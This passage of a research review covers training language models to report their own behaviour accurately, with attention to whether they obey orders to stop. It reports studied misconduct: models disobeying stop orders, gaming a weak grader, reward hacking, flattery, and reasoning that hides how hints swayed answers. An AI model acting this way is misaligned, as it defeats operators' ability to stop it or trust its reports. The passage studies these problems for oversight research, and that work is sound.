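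A small divergence guarantees a small change in behaviour, but only on the prompts where it is measured. *TMS* (2026) proves that if each answer is scored between 0 and 1, a model's average score on a set of prompts cannot change by more than the average of √(2D) over those prompts, where D is the divergence with the trained model's probabilities first. If D is 0.01 for every stop order in a batch, the model's rate of obedience on that batch has changed by at most 14 percentage points, but a divergence of 0.01 on everyday conversation guarantees nothing about stop orders.

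### Explaining the effect of a hint

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to explain how one part of its prompt affected its answer. In the simplest of their three tasks, the prompt is a multiple-choice exam question with an added line such as "Hint: A". They ran the original model on each question with and without the hint, then fine-tuned it to say, when asked, what effect removing the hint had. If the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, for example, they trained it to say that its answer would change to B. They kept a tenth of the 14,042 questions out of training.

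In another task, the model judges who was in the wrong in 24,966 stories from Reddit. The removable text is an opening instruction that presents the story as somebody else's. A flattering model judges more kindly when the story seems to be the user's own. In the third task, the model receives harmless and harmful requests along with a description of the user, such as a sex-education teacher or an assistant at a children's homework club. A separate model decides whether each reply is a refusal.

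After training, they ran the model with and without the removable text and built a new set of correct explanations from its current behaviour. They could then check whether the model's explanations described its old or current behaviour. This check only works on cases where the two differ.

| Task | Text removed | Explanations favouring current over old behaviour, where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
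| Exam questions | A hint at the answer | 79% |
| Moral judgements | An instruction framing the story | 82% |
| Refusals | A description of the user | 63% |

If the model had only memorised its training labels, these figures would be well below 50%, because every label described the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling, and they also found it on the exam questions in four other models of 4 to 32 billion weights. Qwen3-8B lacked this ability before this training, when it gave the right explanation only 14–18% of the time, even with worked examples in its prompt.

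Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the model's explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. With the penalty, the model gave the same pair of answers as the original (one with the hint, one without) on about 86% of the exam questions during training. Without it, the figure was about 54%, and nearly all of the change was in the answers to hinted questions. Training the model to describe how hints affected it had therefore changed their effect. Since the labels described the original model, this was drift away from the labels rather than a self-fulfilling shift towards them.

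Even with the penalty, the model's behaviour might have become easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a second copy of the original Qwen on the first trained model's behaviour and explanations. The second copy explained the first with 78.5% accuracy, the same accuracy the first had reached in explaining the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The first trained model explained its own behaviour with about 88% accuracy. Its explanations were accurate both when the hint mattered and when it did not, which a model that always gave the same answer could not achieve.

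### How closely the labels must fit

A light penalty was enough to produce coupling. Guo and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ across five orders of magnitude on the exam questions, and the explanations fitted current behaviour better than old behaviour once λ reached about 0.005. At about the same weight, the trained model's answers began to agree much more with the original model's. They suspected that the penalty works indirectly, by keeping the model's behaviour close enough to the labels that most of them remain true.

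To test this, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched. At 60% or below, the explanations fitted neither the old behaviour nor the current one. The model kept about half of the original model's answer pairs throughout, so closeness to the original could not explain the threshold.

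Although the penalty was on during these runs, about half of the answer pairs still changed. The likely reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It was five times higher than in the main experiments because, at the usual rate, the wrong labels did not damage the explanations enough to show a threshold. The 70% figure therefore applies to one model on one task at this higher learning rate.

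Two other experiments count against the researchers' hypothesis. When they raised the learning rate, the model drifted far from the behaviour that its labels described, yet the explanations' advantage on current behaviour grew. Part of this growth could be arithmetic, because more drift leaves more cases in which the old and current behaviour differ. But the runs without a penalty show that drift alone does not produce an advantage. Guo and colleagues leave this as an open problem, and suggest that large updates might push the model to build its explanations from the computation that already produces its behaviour.

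The other experiment used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many. Behaviour drifted less than under full fine-tuning, so the labels should have remained a better fit, but coupling was absent at ranks up to 80 and appeared only at ranks of 96 and above. Close agreement between labels and behaviour therefore seems neither sufficient for coupling nor strictly necessary. The abstract of the paper's conference version makes a stronger claim, that Guo and colleagues saw coupling "only when" the labels stayed similar enough to the model's behaviour.

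### Training on another model's explanations

In the experiment most relevant to self-fulfilling predictions, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations that were often false, replacing some or all of its labels with ones describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of the exam questions, so when all the labels were Llama's, nearly half of them were wrong for Qwen. The penalty still kept the trained model's behaviour close to the original Qwen's.

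Qwen did not answer more like Llama as the share of Llama labels rose, as it should have if training on a false prediction pulls behaviour towards it. At every mixture, the trained model agreed with the original Qwen on about 80% of the answer pairs and with Llama on about 55%. Its explanations also matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, the original Qwen's or the mixed labels it had trained on. But their accuracy fell from 88% with only Qwen's labels to 69% with only Llama's.

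For stop orders, this suggests that a developer could train a model on the record of a similar but more obedient one without making it more obedient, and that the trained model's reports would still lean towards its own conduct. But every run used the penalty, which is meant to resist the kind of change in behaviour being tested for. The result shows that a model trained with the penalty can be trained on false predictions without coming to fulfil them. A model trained without it might behave differently, and testing this would take a run with false labels and λ set to zero.

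The experiment also seems to conflict with the 70% threshold, since coupling persisted even though the training labels agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of questions. The lower learning rate in this experiment may explain the difference. The source of the wrong labels may also matter, because they were Llama's answers here but random in the threshold experiment. Guo and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered.

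### Evidence from inside the model

Coupling would make sense if the trained model used the same internal steps to work out its explanation as it uses to produce its answer. To look for such steps, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer. The researchers took two exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They copied activations from the first question into the model's run on the second, one layer and word position at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards the first question's answer. They then copied the activations in the same way while the model was explaining itself, and measured how far the explanation moved.

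The correlation between the two effects across positions was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 for the model trained without it and 0.20 for the untrained model. The untrained model serves as a baseline because copying information about a question into the model could affect any later output that depends on the question.

The evidence is weaker for the other half of the explanation, about what the model would answer without the hint. When the researchers repeated the analysis with that answer, the two effects moved together when they copied activations in one direction between the questions but not in the other. The researchers have no explanation for this difference. The effects were also smaller, and the copied words differed between the two prompts, which adds noise. A shared location doesn't prove a shared computation, since later layers could use the same activations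 in different ways to produce the answer and the explanation.

If answers and explanations share internal steps, explanations should also match behaviour the model learns from other training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a model to explain its responses to hints on ordinary exam questions while also teaching it arbitrary answers to nonsense ones, such as which label a fictitious scheme assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The training included no explanations for nonsense questions, but the model's explanations were 90.5% accurate on the nonsense questions it had learned and 79.8% accurate on new ones. A second model, trained only on the ordinary questions, explained the first model's nonsense answers no better than chance.

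They also mixed in more realistic training, including conversations rewritten to sound warmer, which tend to make a model more flattering, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. Behaviour shifted in all four mixtures they tried, and the explanations matched the new behaviour better than the original behaviour. A developer could therefore hope to train a model's reports once and have them follow later changes in its deference without measuring new labels. The side effects varied, and one of the two mixtures they checked on standard tests lowered the model's scores by about 7 points on truthfulness and about 5 on school mathematics.

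### Predicting the effect of edits to real prompts

Hints are convenient because the researcher already knows which words to remove, whereas an operator who wants to know why a model ignored an order usually doesn't. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a cause. Its system runs a model many times on prompts taken mostly from real conversations and looks for surprising behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

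Each edit becomes a yes-or-no training question, placed after the model's own reply, about whether that edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if at most 15, and they discarded the cases in between. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Claude Opus 4.6 investigated the small model. They had the large model investigate itself, to rule out the possibility that it was learning only from a stronger investigator.

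Karvonen and colleagues then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. Some hints were remarks in the prompt about the right answer to an exam question, and others were the user's opinion about a moral story. In half of the test cases, the hint had changed the model's answer. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same questions.

| Model and task | Said yes when the hint mattered | Said yes when it did not | Opus 4.8, same cases (mattered, did not) |
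|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, moral stories | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, moral stories | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% | 62%, 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said that the user's opinion had changed its verdict, and the large model almost always said that it had not. Qwen3-8B learned to distinguish the two cases very well on the moral stories but only moderately on the exam questions. After training, the large model still said no in 89% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict, although the probabilities behind its yes-or-no answers separated the cases better than the answers did. An operator who read only the answers would conclude that users hardly ever sway this model.

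Training also improved both models on new investigations, including some based on transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that stages scenarios to provoke misconduct in models. Both ended up about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts, and slightly more accurate when Karvonen and colleagues included the vaguer cases they had filtered out. Training the models to answer "why did you do that?" in their own words worked less well. Their explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled strong models trying to predict the effect of an edit, though they helped weak ones.

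Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, and repeated this with examples about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it, which leaves open whether the models were using any knowledge of themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models on hinted questions. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear across a broader range of behaviour. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

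Two details of Karvonen and colleagues' method might also matter. They used LoRA at rank 64, below the rank at which Guo and colleagues first saw coupling in the same Qwen model, and they scored predictions against the original model's behaviour. A trained model that correctly described its own changed behaviour would therefore have lost marks.

In a further run that they describe as preliminary, Karvonen and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with a KL penalty on 1% of the training samples, using general conversation. The retrained model's divergence from the original on held-out transcripts was 0.03, which they compare to the effect of storing the model's weights at lower precision. The penalty also preserved the model's ability to reason before answering, which ordinary fine-tuning had damaged. The model's predictions did not improve, so drift from the original was probably not what had limited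 them. Karvonen and colleagues still think the penalty could be useful in practice, because a developer could add self-explanation training at the very end without altering the behaviour that earlier training had produced.

### Applying the penalty to stop orders

Neither group included a deference task. The closest is refusal, but a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still ignore an order to stop. The questions would be easy to adapt to deference. For example, a developer could ask a model whether it would still have carried on if the order had announced a cancellation instead of a production emergency. Biyani and colleagues found that this change of wording cut Qwen's disobedience on Terminal-Bench 2 by 25 points. But Karvonen and colleagues discard effects between 15 and 50 points, so their method would have excluded one of the largest wording effects in the stop-order data.

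Very obedient models would again be a problem, because nearly all their labels would be the same. Guo and colleagues had this problem in part of their refusal task. Replies so rarely turned into refusals when the user's description was removed that the model never learned to predict this change.

The penalty would also have to cover the right prompts. Guo and colleagues applied it to the kind of question they were testing, while Karvonen and colleagues applied it to general conversation, where stop orders rarely occur. Even on suitable prompts, averaging the penalty over every word could hide a change. If a model went from obeying an order 99.9% of the time to obeying it 5% of the time, and the decision depended on one word in a thousand-word transcript, the average divergence per word would rise by only 0.003. A developer would do better to apply the penalty at the point where the order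 arrives, and then test the model on the orders again.

A penalty that works preserves bad behaviour along with good. A model that obeyed 60% of destructive orders would still obey about 60%, but its reports would be more accurate. Raising its rate of obedience would take separate training on stop orders. Results with mixed training suggest that the reports might follow the improvement, but those results come from an 8-billion-parameter model that was explaining hints and refusals.

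## Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between reports and behaviour

A KL penalty is meant to limit changes in a model's behaviour while training corrects its reports. A reward for agreement can be increased by changing either the reports or the behaviour, so researchers can choose to update one or both. Pres and colleagues tried each option on the same model using their method, Self-CTRL. Their results are the most direct evidence on the effects of that choice, although none of their tasks involves a stop order.

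### The objective and its two terms

Let r be the model's report on how it handles a class of requests, b its response to one request of that class, and φ(r, b) a score for how well the two fit. Training minimises

L = −E[φ(r, b)],

the negative of the average score. Self-CTRL does this with a policy gradient, a standard form of reinforcement learning. On average, each update moves the weights in the direction

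E[φ(r, b) × (∇ log P(b) + ∇ log P(r))].

P(b) and P(r) are the probabilities the model gave to the response and the report, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. When a report and a response fit well, the update makes both more probable. Keeping only the first term gives behaviour training, and keeping only the second gives report training (the paper calls it explanation training). Mixed training gives each term half the weight. Because responses and reports come from the same weights, training only one can still change the other, so Pres and colleagues add a KL penalty on the untrained side.

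At each step in the refusal task described below, Self-CTRL scores eight candidate reports from the model against the single response the model is most likely to give. It likewise scores eight candidate responses against the model's most likely report. This shortcut would matter for a destructive stop order that the model obeys 60% of the time. The most likely response is to obey, so the report "I would stop" would get full marks at every step despite being wrong in four runs out of ten. The paper mentions scoring every report against every response as an alternative. That would count the runs in which the model disobeys, but a model that could only report yes or no would still score highest by always reporting yes.

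### Reporting the bias of a coin

The coin task avoids this problem because the report is a probability and each response contains many outcomes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned, by ordinary fine-tuning, to write out flips of 100 named coins. For 50 of them it also learned to state the coin's bias, in the form of a short computer program. For the rest it saw only flips. Pres and colleagues then applied report training to 40 of those remaining coins and held out the other ten. The reward for stating a probability of heads p was

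[h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t),

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails in the model's own sequence of flips. This is a strictly proper score, so an honest report wins as long as the flips stay as they are. To keep them that way, the researchers penalised the model for departing from a stored sample of its earlier flips.

R² measures the fit between stated and actual biases. It is 1 for perfect reports, 0 for a model that always states the average bias, and negative for reports worse than that. Against the model's own flips, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 training coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the held-out coins. The reports on held-out coins also fitted the true biases, with an R² of 0.63. Training cannot change the true biases, so the reports must have improved. A comparison model that had learned the correct biases of all 90 other coins did no better against its own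 flips on the held-out ten (0.62) and only slightly better against the true biases (0.69).

The errors were still large. The held-out coins had biases spread evenly from 10% to 90%, so an R² of 0.63 implies a typical error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 26 if the model always stated the average. Reports this accurate would distinguish stop orders that a model usually obeys from those it usually ignores, but they would often fail to distinguish a 60% obedience rate from a 75% one. The held-out result comes from only ten coins and one training run.

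### Reporting when it would refuse

In the other task, the report is a rule of two or three sentences about which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues took 756 user requests that test safety principles, covering eight of ten categories, and asked the same Llama model to state its rule for each category. No formula determines whether a response follows such a rule, so φ is the average verdict of eight judges. Each judge is the same Llama model, with four instructed to favour a moral framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and four to reject one. The researchers hoped that vague rules would divide the judges and precise rules would not.

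To test the trained models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without reading the model's rule. The first row below gives the share of Gemini's errors that reading the rule removed. For the second row, Gemini used each rule to write requests that the model should refuse. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and a harmful reply counts as a success.

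| | Before training | Reports only | Both | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors removed by reading the rule | −9% | 81% | 66% | −29% |
| Refused requests that the rule said it would refuse | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 15% | a smaller fall | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

The paper is inconsistent about how often the untrained model refused harmless requests, so that cell holds two figures. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed within about two points of the original in every run.

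Report training made the model's stated rule a better guide to its behaviour. Based on the published scores, Gemini's accuracy at predicting that behaviour with the rule rose from about 71% before training to 95% after. Without the rule, accuracy was 73% both times, which suggests that the behaviour itself had not become easier to predict. Behaviour training did make it easier to predict, raising accuracy without the rule to 78.5%, but reading the rule then lowered accuracy to about 72%.

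Pres and colleagues explain this by the vagueness of the original rules. Training a model to satisfy a vague rule makes it generally more cautious, which an outsider can predict without the rule. In a comparison that supports this, they trained another copy using a judge that never saw any stated rule and only assessed whether the model would endorse giving the response. On the test in the second row, this copy did slightly better than the one given behaviour training. Much of the improvement in behaviour may therefore have come from the model judging its own responses, and little from the rule it had stated. A shift is self-fulfilling only if training on the prediction causes it, so the 0.5% figure is weak evidence of one.

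### Two examples about AI authority

A few of the published examples come close to deference because one of the ten categories covers human control over AI. One request was for a company policy giving the AI assistant "ultimate control" over which projects to prioritise. The untrained model drafted the policy. Its rule for this category was about not revealing its inner workings, and no judge found the draft consistent with it. After report training, the model still drafted the policy, but its rule now prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems and for suicide, and all eight judges found the draft consistent with it.

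A reader can learn from the new rule that the model refuses little else in this category. But the report became accurate because the rule now requires less of the model, and the rule no longer concerns human control. The judges had instructions to reject any rule on a different topic from the request, so they should have rejected this one.

Behaviour training went wrong in a different way. The model refused to draft the policy because the policy would concentrate power unaccountably, and a developer would want that refusal. But the model's rule was only that it would not claim to be conscious or to have emotions, so nobody could have predicted the refusal from it. All eight judges still found the rule and the refusal consistent. The refusal may be a real improvement, but the perfect score does not show that the model was keeping a commitment it had made.

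Judges' scores also rose on material left out of training, including two whole categories and two individual principles, one of which is about avoiding a desire for power. This is evidence of transfer, but it is weaker than the scores from Gemini and HarmBench because the judges had approved two poor matches on requests about AI authority.

### A model with too few refusals

The same method achieved much less on Qwen3-8B, a model that complies with most requests. Its judges were nearly unanimous from the first step, so agreement had little room to grow. Vague and precise rules both fitted a long run of compliant answers, and nothing in the training data showed where the model would start refusing. Behaviour and mixed training made Qwen safer on HarmBench, but Qwen's rules hardly helped Gemini predict Qwen's refusals. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests on both sides of the boundary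 between compliance and refusal.

A model that obeys nearly every stop order would have the same problem. GPT-5.6-Sol disobeyed a third of one per cent of its orders on Terminal-Bench 2. At that rate, running Self-CTRL on 756 such orders with eight sampled responses each would produce about 20 disobedient responses out of 6,048. Almost every group of eight would contain only obedient responses, so the training would have nothing to compare within those groups.

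### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is a kind of report on how they reached the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer an altered question. In their main setting, they add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, to a two-option question. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts its answer to the same question without the hint. The model is rewarded for reporting that a hint changed its answer and for not attributing its answer to a hint that had no effect. It earns nothing extra for ignoring hints.

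The headline gain of 35 points is in a score that combines the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator catches with the share of other answers that it correctly clears. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares, so a simulator that always gives the same verdict gets zero. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and said she thought not. Before training, the model agreed with her, and in its reasoning it mentioned her opinion but not that it had affected the answer. After training, it still agreed, but wrote that it would otherwise have said that eating the doughnut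 was wrong and was adjusting its answer to match her view.

The reward can change the model's answers as well as its reasoning, because each training example is a single text containing both. To limit this, Hase and Potts mix in the model's own answers to the questions without hints. A simulator that saw only the final answers did no better after training than before, which suggests that the reasoning had changed and the answers mostly had not. The effect on answers also depends on a weight the researchers chose, which gives reasoning five times the normal reward when it corrects a simulator that would otherwise have been wrong. This usually happens when a hint has swayed the model, so training on such an example reinforces the swayed answer along with the admission. Hase and Potts found that raising the weight above five can make models follow hints more often, and lowering it can make them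 follow hints less often. Rewarding honest admissions of disobedience in this way could therefore make a model disobey more often.

The gain was only about two points when another model rewrote the questions more freely, by reversing them or asking about something similar. The reasoning became more informative on two of the four question sets. On the other two, the improvement came from answers that had become easier to predict without any reasoning. A fifth set, of general exam questions, showed no improvement.

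One of their side experiments suggests a reason. They moved the hint from the original question to the altered one, so the model had to explain how it would respond to a hint it had not seen. It could only guess which hint to discuss, and its reasoning did not help when it guessed wrong. An operator who asks about overnight stop orders at least names the event but cannot give their exact wording, and Qwen 3.8 27B's obedience varied by 25 points depending on the wording.

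Training transferred to new hints and new subjects. A smaller model trained on exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions it had not trained on. Training did not transfer between hints and freely rewritten questions. It barely helped with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect, where Qwen3-235B-A22B's score rose only from 53% to 57%. With hints in favour of an answer, the same model's score rose from 34% to 72%. A stop order also tells a model not to do something, but it is an instruction rather than evidence, so it is unclear whether training would help as little there.

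Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the large gain. In the main hint experiments, the model also rewrote its own misleading reasoning and then trained on the corrected version. With rewriting, it scored 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach the same score. Rewriting also did better on new hints, scoring 81% compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone.

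### Rewarding a confession separately

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI method in which a model that has finished a task lists the instructions its answer should have followed and reports whether it followed them. A judge model scores this report for accuracy, and the score does not affect the reward for the task. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a blog post in which four of the researchers compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line". The model can earn a reward for reporting its own misconduct and keep any reward the misconduct earned.

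The confession reward applies only to the confession, so it doesn't directly reward changes in how the model does the task. A model that ignored a stop order and admitted it would score as well on the confession as one that stopped and said so. This protects the report from the pressure in Self-CTRL's behaviour term, but it doesn't directly encourage deference, as a developer might hope honest reporting would. Because the model uses the same weights for the task and the confession, the training could still make it more or less deferential.

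Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. It was already good at confessing before training, and training made it slightly better. They tested it on kinds of misconduct it had not trained on, and a separate judge checked whether each confession mentioned the specific fault. Their error analysis found no confession that left out a fault on purpose, either before or after training, so the improvement probably came from more thorough reports rather than less lying. On some tests, the trained model also confessed slightly more often to faults it had not committed, as would happen if training had simply made it more likely to say yes.

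In another experiment, the model learned to fool a weak grader about how many words it had written on each line. As it learned to do this, the rate at which it confessed to the wrong word counts rose to 100%. There was no comparison run without confession training, so the confession reward may not have caused the rise.

A confession also comes after the event, when the model has the transcript and need only recognise that it carried on after an order to stop. That would help an operator review the logs afterwards, but not decide beforehand whether to leave the model running overnight.

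### Whether to pull behaviour up to a commitment

Suppose a model reports that it will always stop when told to, but obeys only 60% of destructive orders. Training its behaviour could raise its obedience to match its report. The argument for this is that "I will stop" can be a commitment as well as a forecast. A promise to repay a loan is supposed to affect whether the borrower repays, and nobody trusts it less for that.

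Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give practical reasons for training behaviour to fit reports, which they call "self-alignment", rather than training reports to fit behaviour, which they call "self-description". Models often claim to behave better than they do, and the claim can supply the training signal. Judging whether a response matches a claim is also easier than writing the ideal response. A developer can read and approve a one-sentence commitment much faster than they can review thousands of runs. Blandfort and Pawar's measurements give some support, because models predicted less misconduct for themselves than for AI agents in general. If the same holds for stop orders, the report will usually be a better training target than the behaviour.

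Anyone who wants to use reports for oversight has reason to object to this reward. Before training, a report and a behavioural test are separate measurements, and each can expose an error in the other. Once training has pushed the behaviour to fit the report, agreement on those situations shows little more than that the training worked there. Developers can measure the behaviour again after training, which fully answers the objection when the behaviour is easy to test, but not when it is hard to test, as with obeying a stop order that destroys a week of work.

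Self-CTRL partly supports this objection. After behaviour training, reading the model's rule made Gemini's predictions worse. But after mixed training, reading the rule removed 66% of Gemini's errors on new borderline requests, even though the behaviour had changed too. A report can evidently remain informative after training changes the behaviour it describes. An evaluator other than the judge that supplied the reward has to check whether it does, using the new behaviour.

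The reward also doesn't depend on which commitment the model makes. A model that said it would ignore a stop order in the middle of a database migration, and currently ignored half of them, would get a higher reward by ignoring the rest. No experiment here has tested this directly, because none trained a model to act on a stated refusal of oversight. There is some indirect evidence, since the report-trained Llama dropped its standard on AI authority instead of meeting it, and the reward for honest reasoning could make models follow hints more often. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues also cite Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) for the finding that consistency training can amplify flattery in models built to study it. They cite it when discussing how to train models to give the same answer to differently worded prompts, so it applies to reports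 only by analogy.

A defender of this method could propose that the developer approve and freeze each commitment before training starts. That would remove most of the danger, but the standard would then come from the developer, who could write "stop when an authorised person tells you to" and train on that without asking the model anything. To be worth using, the model's own statement would have to add something, such as being easier for the model to follow than a rule from outside. The results from the copy of Llama trained without any stated rule provide no evidence that it does.

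Agreement on the trained cases also does not guarantee agreement on new ones. The evidence is fairly encouraging for cases close to the training data, since Self-CTRL's gains extended to new categories of request and Hase and Potts's gains to new subjects. It is discouraging for larger changes, such as the move from hints to rewritten questions. Pres and colleagues did not test their models on deliberately adversarial requests, and they expect the method to miss behaviour too rare to appear in the samples. When a model already obeys nearly every order, an operator most needs to hear about the rare failures. Behaviour training could remove the failures that the sampled orders bring out, yet leave a model that still reports that it always stops and still fails on orders nobody sampled.

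## When describing a disposition is enough to produce it

Self-CTRL's behaviour term rewards a model for acting as it said it would. Experiments on people and on language models suggest that stating a disposition can sometimes change behaviour even without such a reward. This matters most for fine-tuning on a fixed record, where the loss does not reward changes in behaviour. If statements about deference can by themselves make a model more or less deferential, the drift that such training causes may have a predictable direction.

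### People who predict their own behaviour

In an experiment that the psychologist S. J. Sherman published in 1980, 49% of the people he asked predicted that they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. When the request came later, 31% of them agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not been asked for a prediction. The forecast was 18 points higher than the predictors' actual rate of agreement and 45 points higher than the other group's. Only a comparison with the other group shows how much predicting changed behaviour, a change psychologists call the self-prophecy effect. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes this result and adopts Sherman's term for such mistaken predictions, "self-erasing" errors.

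Greenwald and colleagues tested whether asking people if they expect to vote makes them more likely to do so. The evening before the 1984 US presidential election, they phoned 60 Ohio State University students who had registered to vote on campus and checked that they knew where and when to vote. The caller then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to ask one more question, "Do you expect that you will vote or not?" All 32 students who were asked said yes. According to county records, 81% to 88% of them voted, depending on how the few who claimed to have voted elsewhere are counted. Among the 28 students who were not asked, 57% to 64% voted.

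The students' predictions look fairly accurate, but they had no resolution. All 32 gave the same answer, so their answers could not identify the four to six who did not vote. If the effect was real, the predictions became more accurate because turnout rose.

There are good reasons to doubt that making a prediction raised turnout. With a standard correction for small samples, the difference in turnout falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. In a companion experiment on registering to vote, students who made a prediction registered about 10 points more often, which could easily be chance. The callers also asked everyone who said yes for their main reason, so giving a reason might have raised turnout instead.

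Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the experiment with people more representative of American voters. Their sample was nearly ten times as large as the original, according to Nickerson and Rogers (2010) in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the study in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Callers phoned voters in a New England town just before a presidential primary in March 2000, drawing cards to assign each voter to one of four groups. One group predicted whether they would vote, another gave a reason for voting, a third did both, and the fourth answered only two demographic questions. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups, whether people had voted often or rarely in the past.

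Reviews that pool many experiments find a small effect that shrinks as the methods improve. For something that half of people would do anyway, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations raises the share to about 60%, and an effect of 0.06 raises it to less than 53%.

- Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, found an effect of 0.24 across 116 published tests, or 0.15 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. It was 0.31 for students and 0.12 for other people.
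- Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, found 0.14 across 96 studies.
- Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found 0.06 across 43 randomised trials. In the six trials whose researchers had published their plans in advance, with about 59,000 participants between them, the effect was −0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

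The six preregistered trials mostly used health questionnaires about attitudes, intentions or habits, so they are not a clean test of self-prophecy. Wood and colleagues found a larger effect for prediction questions (0.29) than for intention questions (0.12), although the difference could be due to chance. They also found no reliable effect on risky or undesirable behaviour.

Nobody has established why predictions would change behaviour. UCI News' *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016), reporting on a more favourable review of 104 studies, attributes the effect to discomfort, because someone who has said she will vote must either vote or persuade herself that voting doesn't matter much. Wood and colleagues tested this explanation and several others against their data and found little support for any of them. The human evidence therefore gives no mechanism to look for in a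 language model. It does show why a study needs a comparison group that isn't asked to predict. Without such groups, the original studies would have shown only that people predict themselves fairly well.

### One conversation or every conversation

A person who makes a prediction on Monday still remembers it on Tuesday. In a language model, this corresponds to two effects that work differently.

If a model says in a conversation that it will stop when told to, the statement stays in its context and may make it more likely to obey a later stop order. The statement does not carry over to new conversations, because the model's weights have not changed. Training the model on the same statement does change the weights, so any effect on behaviour can appear in every later conversation, even when nobody asks for a prediction.

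If a tester asks a model for a prediction and then gives the stop order in the same conversation, the model is like the students Greenwald asked for a prediction. It may then behave differently from a model whose operator never asks, which is like the students who were not asked. Pres and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping reports and responses in separate conversations. An operator might also want the effect, and could ask for a commitment at the start of an overnight run in the hope that the model will honour it. The experiments on models below do not test whether this would work, because they all change the weights.

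### Models trained on descriptions of AI behaviour

Training text can describe a behaviour without demonstrating it. A model that reads "this assistant always answers in French" during training, and later answers in French without any reminder in its prompt, is reasoning out of context. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, credit the idea to Berglund and colleagues (2023) and say that earlier work was limited to narrow tasks, such as learning how a chatbot behaves.

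Hu and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied it to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the request. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about a fictional world. The model Claude is prone to reward hacking in one set and never does it in the other. Neither set contains an example of reward hacking. The researchers trained several models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a mediocre phone.

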